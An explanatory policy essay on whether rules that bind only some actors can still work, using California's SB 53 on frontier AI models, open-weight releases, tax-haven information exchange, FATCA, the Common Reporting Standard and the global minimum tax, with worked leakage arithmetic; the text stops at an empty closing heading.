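# Can AI regulation that covers only some actors still achieve its aims?

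## What partial coverage means and how it can fail

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) bind some of the people who build or use it and leave out others. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a typical case. The state enacted it in September 2025 to lower the risk of a catastrophe, meaning an incident in which an advanced AI model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk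 assessments when they release a new model. Few companies besides OpenAI and Google are that large.

Anyone with enough hardware can run a model comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's without dealing with either company. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released its weights in early November, according to Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who downloads them has the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI systems carry out programming tasks on the command line. It lists scores of 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic.

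The definitions in SB 53 do not exempt foreign companies or downloadable models, so on paper Moonshot has the same duties as OpenAI if it is large enough. But people who download its model have not trained one themselves, so the act does not treat them as frontier developers, and they can alter the model as they like.

Governments have long had to consider whether a rule with such a gap can still achieve its aim. The record on this question is much longer in taxation, money laundering, sanctions and export controls than in AI.

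### Who falls outside a rule

A rule has partial coverage when it binds only some of the actors whose conduct affects its aim. Actors can fall outside it because of where they are, how big they are, what they make, or how they release it.

Of the limits on a law's coverage, territory is the one lawmakers have the least power to remove. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models at the stage when people use them, rates sixteen of twenty possible mechanisms as usable by a single country acting alone. The strongest of the sixteen all bind a cooperative company inside the country, and none reaches a foreign provider that does not sell there.

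Leaving out small firms, by contrast, is a choice. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law. A frontier developer, in general usage, is a company that trains models near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so they usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Some, like California, add a revenue test for the heavier duties. A compute threshold lets a company work out before training starts whether the law will apply to it, and SB 53 lists this among the qualities its definitions should have. But a fixed number becomes outdated, so the act also tells a state department to recommend every year, from 2027, whether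 to change the definitions.

A rule can also cover one kind of product and leave out another. SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Software that a company builds for one job, such as reading X-rays, is not covered, however much computation went into it.

The last form of partial coverage depends on how a model is released. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the parameters of a closed-weight model stay private and users reach it only through an interface the developer controls, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Some rules treat the two kinds differently, as does a White House plan for testing advanced models before release, which exempts open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026).

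A model may fall outside a rule for more than one reason. To an American regulator, Kimi K3.1 Pro is both foreign and open-weight, so closing one of those gaps would leave the other. Evasion is a separate problem. If a company covered by a rule secretly breaks it, regulators need better enforcement, and widening the rule would not help.

### Three routes of leakage

A rule can change the behaviour of people it does not cover, which can make gaps in coverage more damaging. Leakage occurs when the regulated activity moves to, or grows among, these uncovered actors. It can happen in three ways.

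Regulated actors may move out of a rule's reach. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay of March 2026, recalls merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may likewise shift their work to a laxer country. Depositors have similarly moved money from one tax haven to another. The essay explains how developers could avoid regulation this way but doesn't count those who have left, so it doesn't show how large the problem is. Companies could also avoid the rules without relocating, by splitting into smaller companies or by stopping a training run just short of the threshold and finishing it later under another name. California's SB 53 addresses both tactics by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies and counting the computation used for later modifications along with the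 original run.

A regulated company may stay and comply but lose customers to unregulated competitors because the rule has made its product more expensive, slower or more likely to refuse their requests. How many customers leave depends on how close the substitutes are. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put the model's price at half that of Claude Opus 5.5, so some customers had a reason to switch even without regulation. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that general-purpose models cross from one legal system to another with almost no effort, whereas a system for a single task is usually a bespoke product whose data and infrastructure stay in one country. Rules on chatbots are therefore likely to drive away more customers than rules on, say, software that ranks patients in a hospital's emergency department.

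Uncovered actors may also grow without taking customers from covered ones. Suppose a law led the largest American laboratories to train fewer models. They would buy fewer chips and hire fewer engineers, so both would become a little cheaper, and developers outside the law could afford more of each. This would offset part of the reduction in training even if no developer relocated and no customer switched providers.

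Much of the debate about open-weight AI depends on how strong these effects are. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off access to downloadable models would, on its own, push the security problem into less visible and less governable places. This argument addresses the direction of the effect but does not settle whether a tenth of the activity would move there or nearly all of it. The case for or against a rule can depend on that share.

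Leakage includes only the growth outside a rule's coverage that the rule itself causes. Moonshot would very probably have trained its model even if California had never legislated, so its progress is not evidence of leakage. That progress still weakens the rule, because it shrinks the share of the field that the rule covers.

### Counting the net effect

These pieces fit into one formula:

**net effect = covered share × reduction among the covered × (1 − leakage rate)**

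The covered share is the fraction of the harm that comes from actors under the rule. The leakage rate is the increase in harm from uncovered actors divided by the reduction in harm from covered ones.

In a hypothetical industry that causes 100 units of harm a year, a new rule covers the firms responsible for 80 of them. Those firms halve their harm, which removes 40 units. The leakage rate is 25%, so harm from everyone else rises by a quarter of that reduction, or 10 units. The net cut is 30 units, or 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30% of the original total.

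Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows which of them matter. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| Case | Covered share | Cut among the covered | Leakage rate | Net cut, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 50% | 25% | 30 |
| Narrower rule | 50% | 50% | 25% | 18.75 |
| Stricter rule that drives more activity away | 80% | 75% | 60% | 24 |
| Everything the rule removes comes back elsewhere | 80% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
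| More comes back than the rule removed | 80% | 50% | 120% | −8 |

In the third row, the covered firms behave much better than in the first row, but the public is worse off. This is a problem for regulators because strictness and leakage tend to rise together. The outcome in the last row can occur when uncovered actors do the same work more dangerously. In the first example, suppose that the 10 units that reappear outside the rule are units of activity, and that each does twice the harm it did before. Harm outside then rises by 20, the leakage rate for harm is 50%, and the net cut falls from 30 to 20. Leakage can also be negative. If uncovered firms copy the safer practice, because customers come to expect it or because it turns out to be cheap, the rule achieves more than its coverage would suggest.

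The covered share in the formula is the share of harm, not of firms, so a law that binds five firms out of five hundred may cover nearly all the harm. The leakage rate is hard to measure because that requires estimating what uncovered actors would have done without the rule.

### Why the aim matters

The formula adds up units of harm, so it suits aims for which every unit counts the same. These are aggregate aims, which a rule serves in proportion to the total reduction it achieves. Raising tax revenue is a clear example. If a tax rule raises 30 million of a possible 100 million dollars, the treasury keeps the 30 million even though some people escaped the tax.

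Some AI rules instead have a weakest-link aim, one that a single uncovered actor can defeat. For example, the first danger SB 53 lists is a model that gives expert-level help with making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If the goal is that nobody should get such help from an AI model, one careless release would defeat it, however well every other company behaves.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of a harmful release. The chance of at least one harmful release is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a rule covers four of the developers and cuts their chance to 1% each, the overall chance falls to 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9), or 13.5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the developer outside the rule. Eliminating the risk from the other four would only lower the overall chance to 10%, whereas bringing the fifth under the same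 rule would lower it to 4.9%.

A fall from 41% to 13.5% is still a large gain, so the "weakest link" argument doesn't prove that partial rules are useless, though it is sometimes used that way. The size of the gain depends on how dangerous the uncovered developer is. If that developer has a 90% chance of a harmful release, the same rule on the other four lowers the overall risk only from 93% to 90%. Leakage also does more damage when risk depends on the weakest link. In the original example, if the rule leads three more developers to set up outside it, each with a 10% chance of a harmful release, the overall risk climbs back to 37% and nearly all the gain is lost.

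Partial coverage does less harm to a third aim, gathering information, because one company's report is still useful when another company files nothing. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymized yearly summary. But the act encourages, rather than requires, reports about models below its compute threshold, so officials will learn least about the smaller developers that the legislature expects might become dangerous later.

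The fourth aim is to gain time. A rule that cannot keep a capability from everyone forever may still delay its spread while others prepare, for instance by repairing the software that a hacking tool would attack. The length of the delay depends on how far uncovered developers lag behind covered ones. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If those figures hold, a rule on closed models alone would delay the spread of a given hacking skill by some months, probably less than a year.

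But the lag does not shrink steadily. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on its general index. Willison noted that this put it ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag that a government relies on to gain time can therefore change within weeks.

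### Reaching actors outside the rule

Lawmakers who cannot bind everyone directly can sometimes reach the rest through a bottleneck, which is an input, service or market that uncovered actors need and a few covered actors control. General-purpose AI models are a likely bottleneck. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes how a small number of companies train the models on which other firms build, which gives those companies great influence over who can make and sell AI products. Computing power may be another bottleneck, because training a large general-purpose model takes on average about 100 times as much computation as earlier systems did. A bottleneck works as long as uncovered actors have no substitute. For example, a firm that can download a model as good as the one it rented no longer depends on the company it rented from.

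An intermediary is a firm that a regulated person relies on to achieve their aim, such as a bank, an insurer, a cloud company or a website that hosts models. The law can require intermediaries to check users or refuse them service. This may matter even for open-weight models. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which indicates roughly three trillion weights, and very few people own machines that can run a model that size. Most people who want to use it will have to rent computing power from a company that regulators can find and whose licence they can revoke. This check doesn't work for smaller models, because users can run them on a home computer.

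Some agreements between countries contain a backstop rule, which lets participating countries act on what non-participants leave unregulated or untaxed. In AI, a backstop might resemble a proposal in the United Nations University essay that countries admit to their markets only developers that keep auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models. A developer that moved to a laxer country would still have to meet this standard to sell in a stricter one, so it would gain much less by moving. But a condition on sales does little about models that developers give away, because people can download them without buying anything.

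## Tax information exchange between countries and tax havens

A government can tax the interest on someone's savings only if it knows about the savings. French banks report interest to the tax authority, so a French household cannot hide what it earns there. For decades Swiss banks reported nothing to France, so a household with money there could leave the interest off its tax return with little risk. Tax havens are places that attract foreign money by combining low taxes with secrecy. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that havens held about 8% of the world's household financial wealth.

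Since 2009 governments have tried to make tax havens share bank information, first through treaties between pairs of countries and later through a common standard for yearly reports. Neither approach covered every country or kind of asset, but the yearly reports worked much better.

### The treaties of 2009

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had been asking tax havens to sign treaties to exchange tax information since the late 1990s, and most had refused. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12. All the havens agreed within five days. They signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

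The 12 required treaties covered only a small share of a haven's more than 200 possible partners. Covering every pair of haven and partner would have taken about 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman found only 1,025 cases by mid-2011 in which a new treaty or a change in a haven's law allowed information exchange. Havens could also choose whom to sign with, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens. A treaty between Jersey and the British Virgin Islands counted towards the 12, although it did not help France collect its taxes.

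The treaties also required little of the havens that signed them, which had to provide information only on request. The tax authority making the request had to name the taxpayer and present a well-documented suspicion. It could not ask for a list of all its residents with accounts, so it had to know much of what it wanted to find out before it could ask. The United States made 894 requests under its 80 or so treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

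France and Switzerland amended their tax treaty in August 2009. Soon afterwards, one of France's richest people discussed two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager, who suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. None of the three had agreed to exchange information with France. Someone had taped the conversation, and after the press obtained the tapes, the money eventually went back to France.

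### Where the deposits went

To find out how common such moves were, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks. The figures gave the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. This let them follow French deposits in Switzerland separately from French deposits in the Cayman Islands. They estimated this equation:

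**log(deposits) = α + β × signed + pair effect + quarter effect + error**

"Signed" equals 1 if the saver's country and the haven have a treaty in that quarter, and 0 otherwise. The pair effect controls for lasting features of the two countries, such as a common language, and the quarter effect controls for worldwide events such as the financial crisis. After these controls, β measures the change in deposits under a treaty compared with deposits that no treaty covered. The estimate is −0.1156, a fall of about 11%, since e^(−0.1156) = 0.891.

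An unrelated slump in the havens that signed treaties could have produced the same pattern. To check, Johannesen and Zucman ran the equation on deposits that banks hold with each other, which play no part in personal tax evasion, and found that treaties had no effect on them.

Evaders' deposits probably fell by more than 11%, because that figure includes deposits owned by multinational companies that had no reason to react. If evaders owned half of the money, their deposits fell by about 22%. So even a weak threat of detection led evaders to move a sizeable minority of their hidden money.

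But the money stayed in havens, where total deposits remained at around $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven with which it had no treaty, and had no such effect in havens with which it had one. Foreign deposits in Cyprus, which signed two valid treaties with countries that were not havens, grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while those in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%.

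These results give a rough estimate of the leakage rate. Suppose a country's residents keep 10% of their offshore deposits in one haven, and the country signs a treaty with it. In the version of the model that weights treaties by the money they cover, the haven loses about 13.7% of those deposits, or 1.4% of the country's offshore total. Deposits in the other havens, which hold the remaining 90%, rise by 1.2% on average, or about 1.1% of the total. The leakage rate is 1.1 divided by 1.4, or about 80%. But the estimate of the rise is imprecise, and the calculation applies the average across pairs of countries to every pair. The true rate could be far lower, or above 100%.

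Deposits are also only a proxy for the tax that governments wanted to collect. Someone who keeps an account in Zurich and starts declaring the interest has complied, but the deposit figures do not change. Johannesen and Zucman tested for this in Switzerland, where savers from the European Union escaped a withholding tax if they declared their interest at home. Savers from countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland did not increase their declarations any faster than savers from countries without one. Both groups declared only about 10% to 20% of the interest.

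The OECD's own figures were more favourable, counting almost €14 billion in extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman estimated that this corresponded to about $350 billion of newly disclosed assets, out of roughly $6 trillion that households held in havens.

### One agreement or a sequence

Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, argue that signing treaties with havens one at a time made it harder to get them all to stop. Havens compete for clients, so when one leaves the business, the rest gain customers and hiding money becomes more profitable for them. They then have more to lose by stopping, and governments must offer or threaten more to persuade them.

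Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten havens each earn $10 million a year from secret accounts, with competition keeping their fees low. Rich countries could compensate all ten for about $100 million a year. If they instead win the havens over one by one, the last will have no competitors, might earn $60 million a year, and will want that much to stop. Each haven can foresee this, so each would like to be last. An agreement that takes effect only if all ten sign removes the reward for waiting, because if one haven refuses, the agreement fails and that haven still earns only $10 million.

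Elsayyad and Konrad also found, in a theoretical model, that a campaign that closes only some havens may leave the rich countries worse off than before it began. The result fits the evidence from 2009, when the least cooperative havens gained the most deposits. Johannesen and Zucman cite the argument and likewise recommend a single agreement.

One stubborn haven can block an all-or-nothing agreement. Even so, Konrad found in a later paper that, under plausible conditions, full coordination is least likely when governments negotiate in sequence and leave the most unpredictable country until last.

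### Automatic reporting

In 2013 the G20 asked the OECD to design a universal system for exchanging tax information, and the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) the following year. A bank in a participating country must find out where its foreign account holders live for tax purposes. Every year, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, the bank reports their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling assets to its own tax authority, which passes the information to the authority in the account holder's country. If the account belongs to a company that mainly collects passive income such as interest or rent, the bank must also report the people who control the company.

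Countries join through a common agreement, so they need not draft a new treaty with each partner. The first group of banks began collecting data in January 2016, and the first exchanges followed in September 2017. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025, including those of the main havens. The United States, the world's largest financial centre, has not joined.

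Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, tested the new system on the same kind of banking data. They tracked the deposits that residents of 41 European Union (EU) or OECD countries held abroad between late 2014 and autumn 2017, and compared six havens with ordinary countries before and after each passed its CRS law. Deposits in the havens fell by 11.9% relative to those in the ordinary countries.

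That is almost the same as the fall after the 2009 treaties, but it came on top of those treaties and in less time. The fall was larger, at 27.9%, for savers from outside the EU. They faced a bigger change because an earlier EU scheme already taxed or reported the interest that EU residents earned in many havens. Other estimates of the drop in haven deposits range from 12% to 35%, according to a review in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025).

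Some of the money may have gone to the United States. Casi and colleagues found that after January 2016 foreign deposits there rose by 10.9% relative to other non-haven countries. Using the same test, they found no significant rise in Luxembourg, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, all of which had adopted the CRS.

Secrecy plausibly attracted foreign money to the United States. The country gave foreign tax authorities limited information on their residents' accounts and did not identify the owners of shell companies, which have no real business and exist to hold assets. Casi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers sent 2,336 enquiries to American firms that set up companies. Only 62 replies asked for photo identification.

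The American result is less certain than the result for havens. It covers one country after one date, so anything else that drew foreign money to the United States at that time would distort it. The estimate also just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Casi and colleagues looked for an unusual American boom and found none, but they warn against attributing all of the increase to the CRS.

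They also convert both percentages into dollars. Residents of the countries in the study held about $389 billion in the six havens, so a fall of 11.9% is about $46 billion. The same residents held about $551 billion in the United States, so a rise of 10.9% is about $60 billion. These figures can't be combined into a leakage rate of 130% (60 divided by 46), because they come from separate tests, and neither test traced money from the havens to the United States. The $46 billion leaves out every haven for which Casi and colleagues had no data, such as Singapore, and the $60 billion may include money that had never been in a haven.

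### Denmark's results

Under the CRS, money can stay in a haven without remaining hidden. Parrinello reports that total offshore financial wealth has not fallen since the standard came in, but that the part tax authorities cannot see has shrunk. Before the reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90% of their offshore wealth. Researchers working with the Danish tax administration estimated that the CRS closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the difference between the tax that people owe on offshore wealth and the tax they pay. The deposit studies suggest a much smaller effect because they don't count savers who start paying tax but keep their accounts open.

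Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that the Danish findings do not necessarily extend to other countries, and that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. Many of them receive no reports, because the CRS requires a country to be able to collect and securely send data of the same quality before it can receive any.

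Evidence from other countries supports the point about capacity. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) compares tax authorities by the share of income tax returns that people file electronically. Haven deposits fell almost twice as much in countries with a high share as in countries with a low one. Wealth alone does not ensure that a country uses the data. Boas and colleagues report that Norway made little use of its CRS data before 2022, partly because the reports arrived late or did not clearly identify the account's owner.

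How much wealth the CRS captures also depends on where a country's residents hide it. Canadians and Japanese have relatively little wealth in CRS reports, and Boas and colleagues suggest that they may keep more of it in the United States. For five European countries, Boas and colleagues compared the individual wealth that financial centres reported under the CRS with independent estimates of offshore wealth. On average, the reports covered about 70% of the estimates. But an account with two owners can generate two reports for the same balance, and not every country corrects for this. When Boas and colleagues applied the Danish correction to the three countries that had made none, average coverage fell to 54%. Denmark was at 63% and Spain at 37%.

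Even Denmark's CRS reports are incomplete. Companies and other legal entities hold 82% of the wealth in them, and for passive companies the tax authority has information on the real owner in only 60% of cases. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) cites a study which found that about 30% of Danes who regularly move money to or from offshore accounts in their own name do not appear in any CRS report. Bomare and Collin regard that as a minimum because it leaves out accounts that people hold through companies.

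### Gaps in the standard

The CRS covers financial assets, so money moved from shares into a house is no longer reported. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, studied purchases of British property by foreign companies. They found that purchases rose among companies from the havens most exposed to the CRS, and used leaked documents to link the increase to owners from countries that had committed to it. They estimated that the CRS moved £16 billion to £19 billion into British property between 2013 and 2016. Parrinello gives a higher and more recent estimate of about $45 billion, or about 9% of the money that left havens in those years. Some of the rest will have gone into property in other countries, so 9% is a lower limit for this kind of leakage.

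Governments are now trying to close this gap. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchanging information on crypto-assets, which the CRS did not cover either, and 50 had done the same for property. Parrinello expects both schemes to take effect in 2027 and the first exchanges to follow in 2028, if countries pass the necessary laws. Crypto exchanges and wallet providers will have to report their users' identities, balances and transactions, in addition to their duties under money-laundering rules. The property scheme is weaker, since governments will share only information they already have on hand. The United States has separately pursued its own rules on reporting cash purchases of homes.

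Within the financial system, the standard leaves much of the reporting to firms with little reason to do it well. Bomare and Collin examined data that a hacker stole from a small Isle of Man bank with about 4,500 customers. They looked at accounts that people held directly or through companies, but not through trusts. For 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of CRS countries in 2018, the duty to report fell on investment entities, such as trust companies and asset managers, rather than on the bank, because the standard treats these entities as financial institutions. In some cases the client controls the entity, so the report is little better than a self-declaration.

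The 81% may have been reported, but Bomare and Collin could not see what the investment entities sent to the authorities. The bank reported half of the other 19%. The rules exempted about a third of that 19%, for instance because it belonged to a trading company on the island itself or to an older company account below $250,000. The remaining 18% of it looked reportable, but the bank had apparently not reported it, and Bomare and Collin could not determine why. Overall, the standard captured about 90% of the wealth if the investment entities complied fully, and about 10% if they reported nothing.

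The bank was small, but the arrangement is common. In 2021 the Isle of Man had 11 banks and more than 9,000 institutions that reported under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The standard worked well for customers with accounts in their own names, and by 2018 the bank was reporting 98% of the money it should have. People who held accounts through companies could avoid it more easily. After their home country announced an exchange agreement, their companies were about 10% more likely than others to close their accounts.

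A haven can also join the CRS and then do little to enforce it. Alstadsæter and colleagues studied bank transfers from 41 havens into Norway between 2014 and 2018. They concentrated on accounts in one haven whose direct owner was in another, such as a Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, an arrangement evaders have often used. Once the CRS began, transfers from these accounts rose by up to 73% where the haven enforced the standard strictly, which suggests that owners were bringing hidden money into the open. They found no response where enforcement was weak.

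Strict havens differ from lax ones in other ways, such as tending to be richer, so enforcement may not explain the whole contrast. But the result held when Alstadsæter and colleagues left out the richest havens. A lax haven counts as one of the 125 participants, but it may be as useful to an evader as a haven that never joined.

Finally, some people can change which country a bank reports them to. Several states sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and a client who shows the bank a new passport may have the report sent to the wrong government. Parrinello cites research that found deposits in havens from such countries rose by about 50% after those countries began selling citizenship.

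### How the United States made foreign banks report

The United States needed the CRS less because it already had its own system. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010, four years before the OECD published the CRS, which it modeled on FATCA. The act requires foreign financial institutions to identify their American clients and report their accounts to the Internal Revenue Service. If an institution refuses, those who pay it interest, dividends and certain other income from American sources must withhold 30% for the American government.

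The penalty gives the United States leverage over foreign banks that need access to its financial markets. Suppose a Swiss bank holds $5 billion in American securities that yield 4%, or $200 million a year. Refusing to report would cost it up to $60 million a year. If it also manages $500 million of hidden American money for a 1% annual fee, it earns $5 million a year from that business. These numbers are invented, but a large international bank would usually face a similar imbalance. Few banks could give up American investments altogether, since no other market offers a full substitute.

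FATCA therefore did not depend on how many havens signed a treaty. Banks in Singapore and Zurich faced the same penalty, so Americans had much less to gain from moving money between them. Havens that refused to sign the 2009 treaties gained deposits, whereas refusing to comply with FATCA would have lost their banks income.

Cooperation from foreign governments still mattered to FATCA. Casi and colleagues note that until 2012 it was unclear whether the act would work, because other countries had not committed to cooperate. In February 2012, five EU countries joined the United States in a statement supporting automatic exchange. Bilateral agreements eventually covered 113 countries, according to Parrinello. FATCA ended up with a broad network of agreements, but the threat came first and gave governments a reason to sign.

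Bomare and Collin note that the first exchanges took place in 2015 and that by 2018 institutions were reporting roughly $4 trillion in foreign accounts. Americans who hide money abroad sometimes invest it back in American shares while posing as foreigners. Casi and colleagues cite a study by De Simone and others, which found that such investment from havens fell significantly after FATCA. It also found signs that some of the money had moved into property and art, which FATCA does not cover, and that more Americans had given up their citizenship.

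FATCA also has the CRS's weakness in how it treats investment entities. An evader can set up a company that qualifies as a financial institution and so becomes responsible for reporting on its own owner. Tax lawyers call this the shell-bank loophole, and prominent American cases suggest that people have used it.

Few other governments could copy this method. Denmark, for example, has no market that foreign banks cannot do without. Britain made a similar arrangement with the Isle of Man and its other dependencies and overseas territories, but it has close political ties with them, and the CRS later replaced the arrangement. No other country has comparable leverage over the United States, which is probably one reason why the United States can receive detailed reports on its own residents while sending much less in return.

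## The global minimum tax and countries that stay out

Companies also use havens, mostly without secrecy. A multinational group can have a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its patents and charge the group's other subsidiaries for using them. These charges move profit from high-tax countries to the haven, which tax officials call profit shifting.

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a plan under which large multinational groups would pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Tax specialists call this minimum tax Pillar Two because it was the second of the plan's two parts. The OECD published the model law that December in *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), and the first countries applied it in 2024.

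No country has to adopt the tax, and those that stay out agree only to let other countries apply it to companies on their territory. The OECD's *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules* (2025) explain that adoption by a "critical mass" of countries is enough. Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters that by July 2026 more than 60 of the 147 countries and territories in the Inclusive Framework, which negotiates the rules, had adopted the tax.

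### Who collects the missing tax

Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 in a tax haven with a 5% rate. The group has paid 5, which is 10 less than the 15 the minimum tax requires.

The haven can collect first by charging a domestic top-up tax of 10 (formally, a qualified domestic minimum top-up tax). Other countries must credit that payment against any top-up tax they would have charged.

If the haven does nothing, the parent company's country can collect the 10 from the parent under the income inclusion rule. If that country has not adopted the rule, the country of the next holding company down the ownership chain can collect it instead.

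When no parent company is in a country that applies the income inclusion rule, a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the 10 between them.

| Who applies the tax | Who collects the missing 10 | Haven's revenue | Group's total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The haven | The haven | 15 | 15 |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | The parent's country | 5 | 15 |
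| Only other countries where the group operates | Those countries, in shares | 5 | 15 |
| No country where the group operates | Nobody | 5 | 5 |

The example ignores a deduction for real business activity. Groups can reduce the taxable profit by 5% of their payroll and 5% of the value of their tangible assets in the country, and these percentages are higher during a ten-year transition. If the subsidiary had a payroll of 200 and a factory worth 400, it could subtract 30, and the top-up would fall from 10 to 7. A shell company with no staff or tangible assets gets no deduction.

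The model law divides the tax under the backstop rule among the countries that apply it, weighting employees and tangible assets equally. Suppose the parent's country has stayed out, and the group also operates in Germany and Spain, which both apply the rule. If Germany has 80% of the group's employees in the two countries and 60% of its assets, it collects 7 of a total tax of 10, and Spain collects 3. They can collect it by refusing the group's local companies some tax deductions. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, refusing deductions of 28 raises 7. If a local company has too few deductions, the country carries the shortfall into later years.

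The formula counts only countries that apply the backstop rule, so if Spain repealed it, Germany would collect all 10 and the group would save nothing. To escape the tax, the group would have to leave every country that applies the rule, which few large companies could realistically do if those countries include the big European markets.

### Why havens began to tax

If another country will collect the top-up tax, a haven's low rate saves a multinational group nothing. The haven can only decide whether it or the other country gets the money. In 2009, havens that refused to sign information-exchange treaties attracted deposits from havens that signed. A haven that refuses to charge the top-up tax gains no such advantage and loses revenue.

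Many havens have therefore introduced a domestic top-up tax. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) counted 46 jurisdictions with one in January 2026, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. The United Arab Emirates has charged one since January 2025 (Nagraj, 2025). In May 2026 the OECD provisionally approved the domestic taxes of the Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman (EY, 2026). That brought the number of approved domestic taxes to 50, compared with 44 approved parent-country rules, according to the tax news site RegFollower.

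By March 2025, the OECD's list of countries with approved minimum-tax laws of either kind included Barbados, Guernsey, Ireland, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg (Orbitax, *OECD Updates Central Record of Legislation with Transitional Qualified Status*, 2025). That August, RegFollower (2025) reported additions including Gibraltar, the Isle of Man, Jersey and Singapore.

Some people in Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda had feared that multinationals would leave. These jurisdictions now expect large windfalls instead, according to a *Financial Times* report that Speck (2026) summarises in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* Speck also asks whether countries will start to compete for multinationals in other ways, such as through tax incentives.

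The rules leave some room for a haven to offset the minimum tax with refundable tax credits, which a government pays out in cash if the company owes too little tax to use them. The rules count these credits as income, not as a tax cut. Suppose the subsidiary earns 100 and the haven gives it a refundable credit of 10. Its income becomes 110, and the 15% minimum tax on that is 16.5. After the credit, the group pays a net 6.5, close to the 5 it paid before the reform. Governments usually tie such credits to research or investment, so a shell company would struggle to claim one.

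In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework added an allowance for non-refundable tax incentives tied to a company's spending or production in the country. The main cap is 5.5% of payroll or depreciation, whichever is larger. Bruegel warns that poorer countries, which often can't afford to pay cash credits, may again face pressure to offer tax breaks.

### The exemption for smaller groups

The tax applies only to groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. Most companies are much smaller, but the OECD estimates that groups above the threshold account for more than 90% of the global corporate tax base. The exemption spares many companies from calculating their tax rate separately in every country.

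Leakage to the exempt companies is also likely to be small, because a small company cannot shift the profits that a large group stops shifting. Deposits are different, since a saver can move them from one haven to another.

The model law limits the ways a group can stay under the €750 million revenue threshold. It counts the revenue in the whole group's accounts, so dividing the business among subsidiaries does not help. California's SB 53 similarly adds up the revenue of an AI developer's affiliates. One poor year does not remove a group from the tax either, because the group is covered if it reached the threshold in two of the previous four years. Special provisions cover groups that merge or split up.

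### Revenue and profit shifting

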